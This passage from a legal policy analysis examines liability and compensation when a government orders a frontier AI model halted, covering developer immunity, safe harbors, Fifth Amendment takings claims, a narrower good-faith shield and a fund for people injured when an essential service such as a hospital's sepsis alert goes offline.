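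The main argument against immunity is that the cost of a shutdown gives developers a reason to prevent one. A developer that expects to compensate its customers will spend more on safeguards and on ways to turn a model off gradually. Immunity would transfer that cost to customers and patients, who have less control over the model. Customers can partly protect themselves by arranging a backup, but patients usually don't know which model their hospital uses.

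Scholars disagree about broader protections from liability, known as safe harbors. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that developers who submit to approved private oversight should be protected from suits over customers' misuse of their models. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to California's working group on frontier AI, called safe harbors "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and robust protections are lacking. They argued that liability is well suited to these conditions and that insurance should supplement liability, not replace it. Their objection applies strongly to Section 5(q), which removes auditors' liability for a catastrophe. It applies less to a narrow shield for obeying a halt order, because the developer would still be liable for harm its model caused.

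### Suing the government for a taking

The halted developer could ask the government to compensate it for lost revenue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. The claim would normally go to the US Court of Federal Claims, and precedent would make it hard to win.

During the Second World War, the government ordered most gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for the war effort. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners, because the government had not taken over or used the mines. The Court had earlier upheld compensation for the owner of a coal mine that the government seized and took charge of running. A developer would therefore have a much better claim to compensation if officials took and used its model than if they only ordered the developer to stop.

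The length of a halt would matter too. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be offline for up to 135 days before the first renewal. Rivals may overtake the model in that time, so a developer could argue that a short halt destroys much more of a model's value than a short building freeze destroys of land's value. Courts would weigh that loss against the reasons for the order and what investors should have expected. A developer also has little claim to payment for losing the right to run something that endangers the public.

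A company might have a stronger claim for compensation if the halt order was mistaken. In 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for the CDC's eviction ban, even though the CDC had lacked authority to impose it. But the landlords complained that the government had forced them to let tenants occupy their property, which a halt order would not do.

Customers would have an even weaker claim. In 1923, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed nothing to a buyer whose contract became useless when officials requisitioned a steel company's entire output, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. On that reasoning, the hospitals could not recover their $4 million from the government.

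### A narrower shield

Congress could protect companies from contradictory duties without copying the PREP Act. It could grant immunity only for what an order requires and for further steps a company reasonably and in good faith believes are necessary to comply. That would probably protect a decision like Anthropic's to cut off all users. The immunity should still apply if a court later strikes down the order, as Section 707's does, because a company has to obey before it knows how the court will rule.

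The liability protection should not cover harm from the model itself, misleading statements to investors, or a grossly careless shutdown. Customers should get refunds for service they did not receive. To avoid rewarding delay, Congress could extend the protection for a few days to a developer that reports a serious danger and restricts its model before an order arrives. Requiring a written report would make it harder for companies to use safety as an excuse for dropping unprofitable customers.

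The liability protection would also need an end date. It could cover conduct while an order is in force and during a short period afterward for restarting the model safely. The law could bar officials from extending the protection separately, a power HHS used with the COVID-19 immunity. An AI company would have less need of such an extension, because it can resume service once the order ends.

Officials could prevent some injuries by writing better orders. An order that restricted only uses related to cyberattacks might leave the hospital's sepsis alerts running. Another might give the hospital time to switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Neither option works if running the model at all is dangerous and no safe replacement exists.

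For those cases, Congress could pay people who suffer serious physical injuries because an essential service went offline. Claims would be hard to decide, since the hospital's patient might have lost her leg even if the alert had worked. The fund would need money and staff before the first order to avoid the slow start of the compensation program for COVID-19 products. Congress could charge the largest developers a fee and delay the immunity until the fund held a set amount. Otherwise, companies could be protected years before injured people had a working program.
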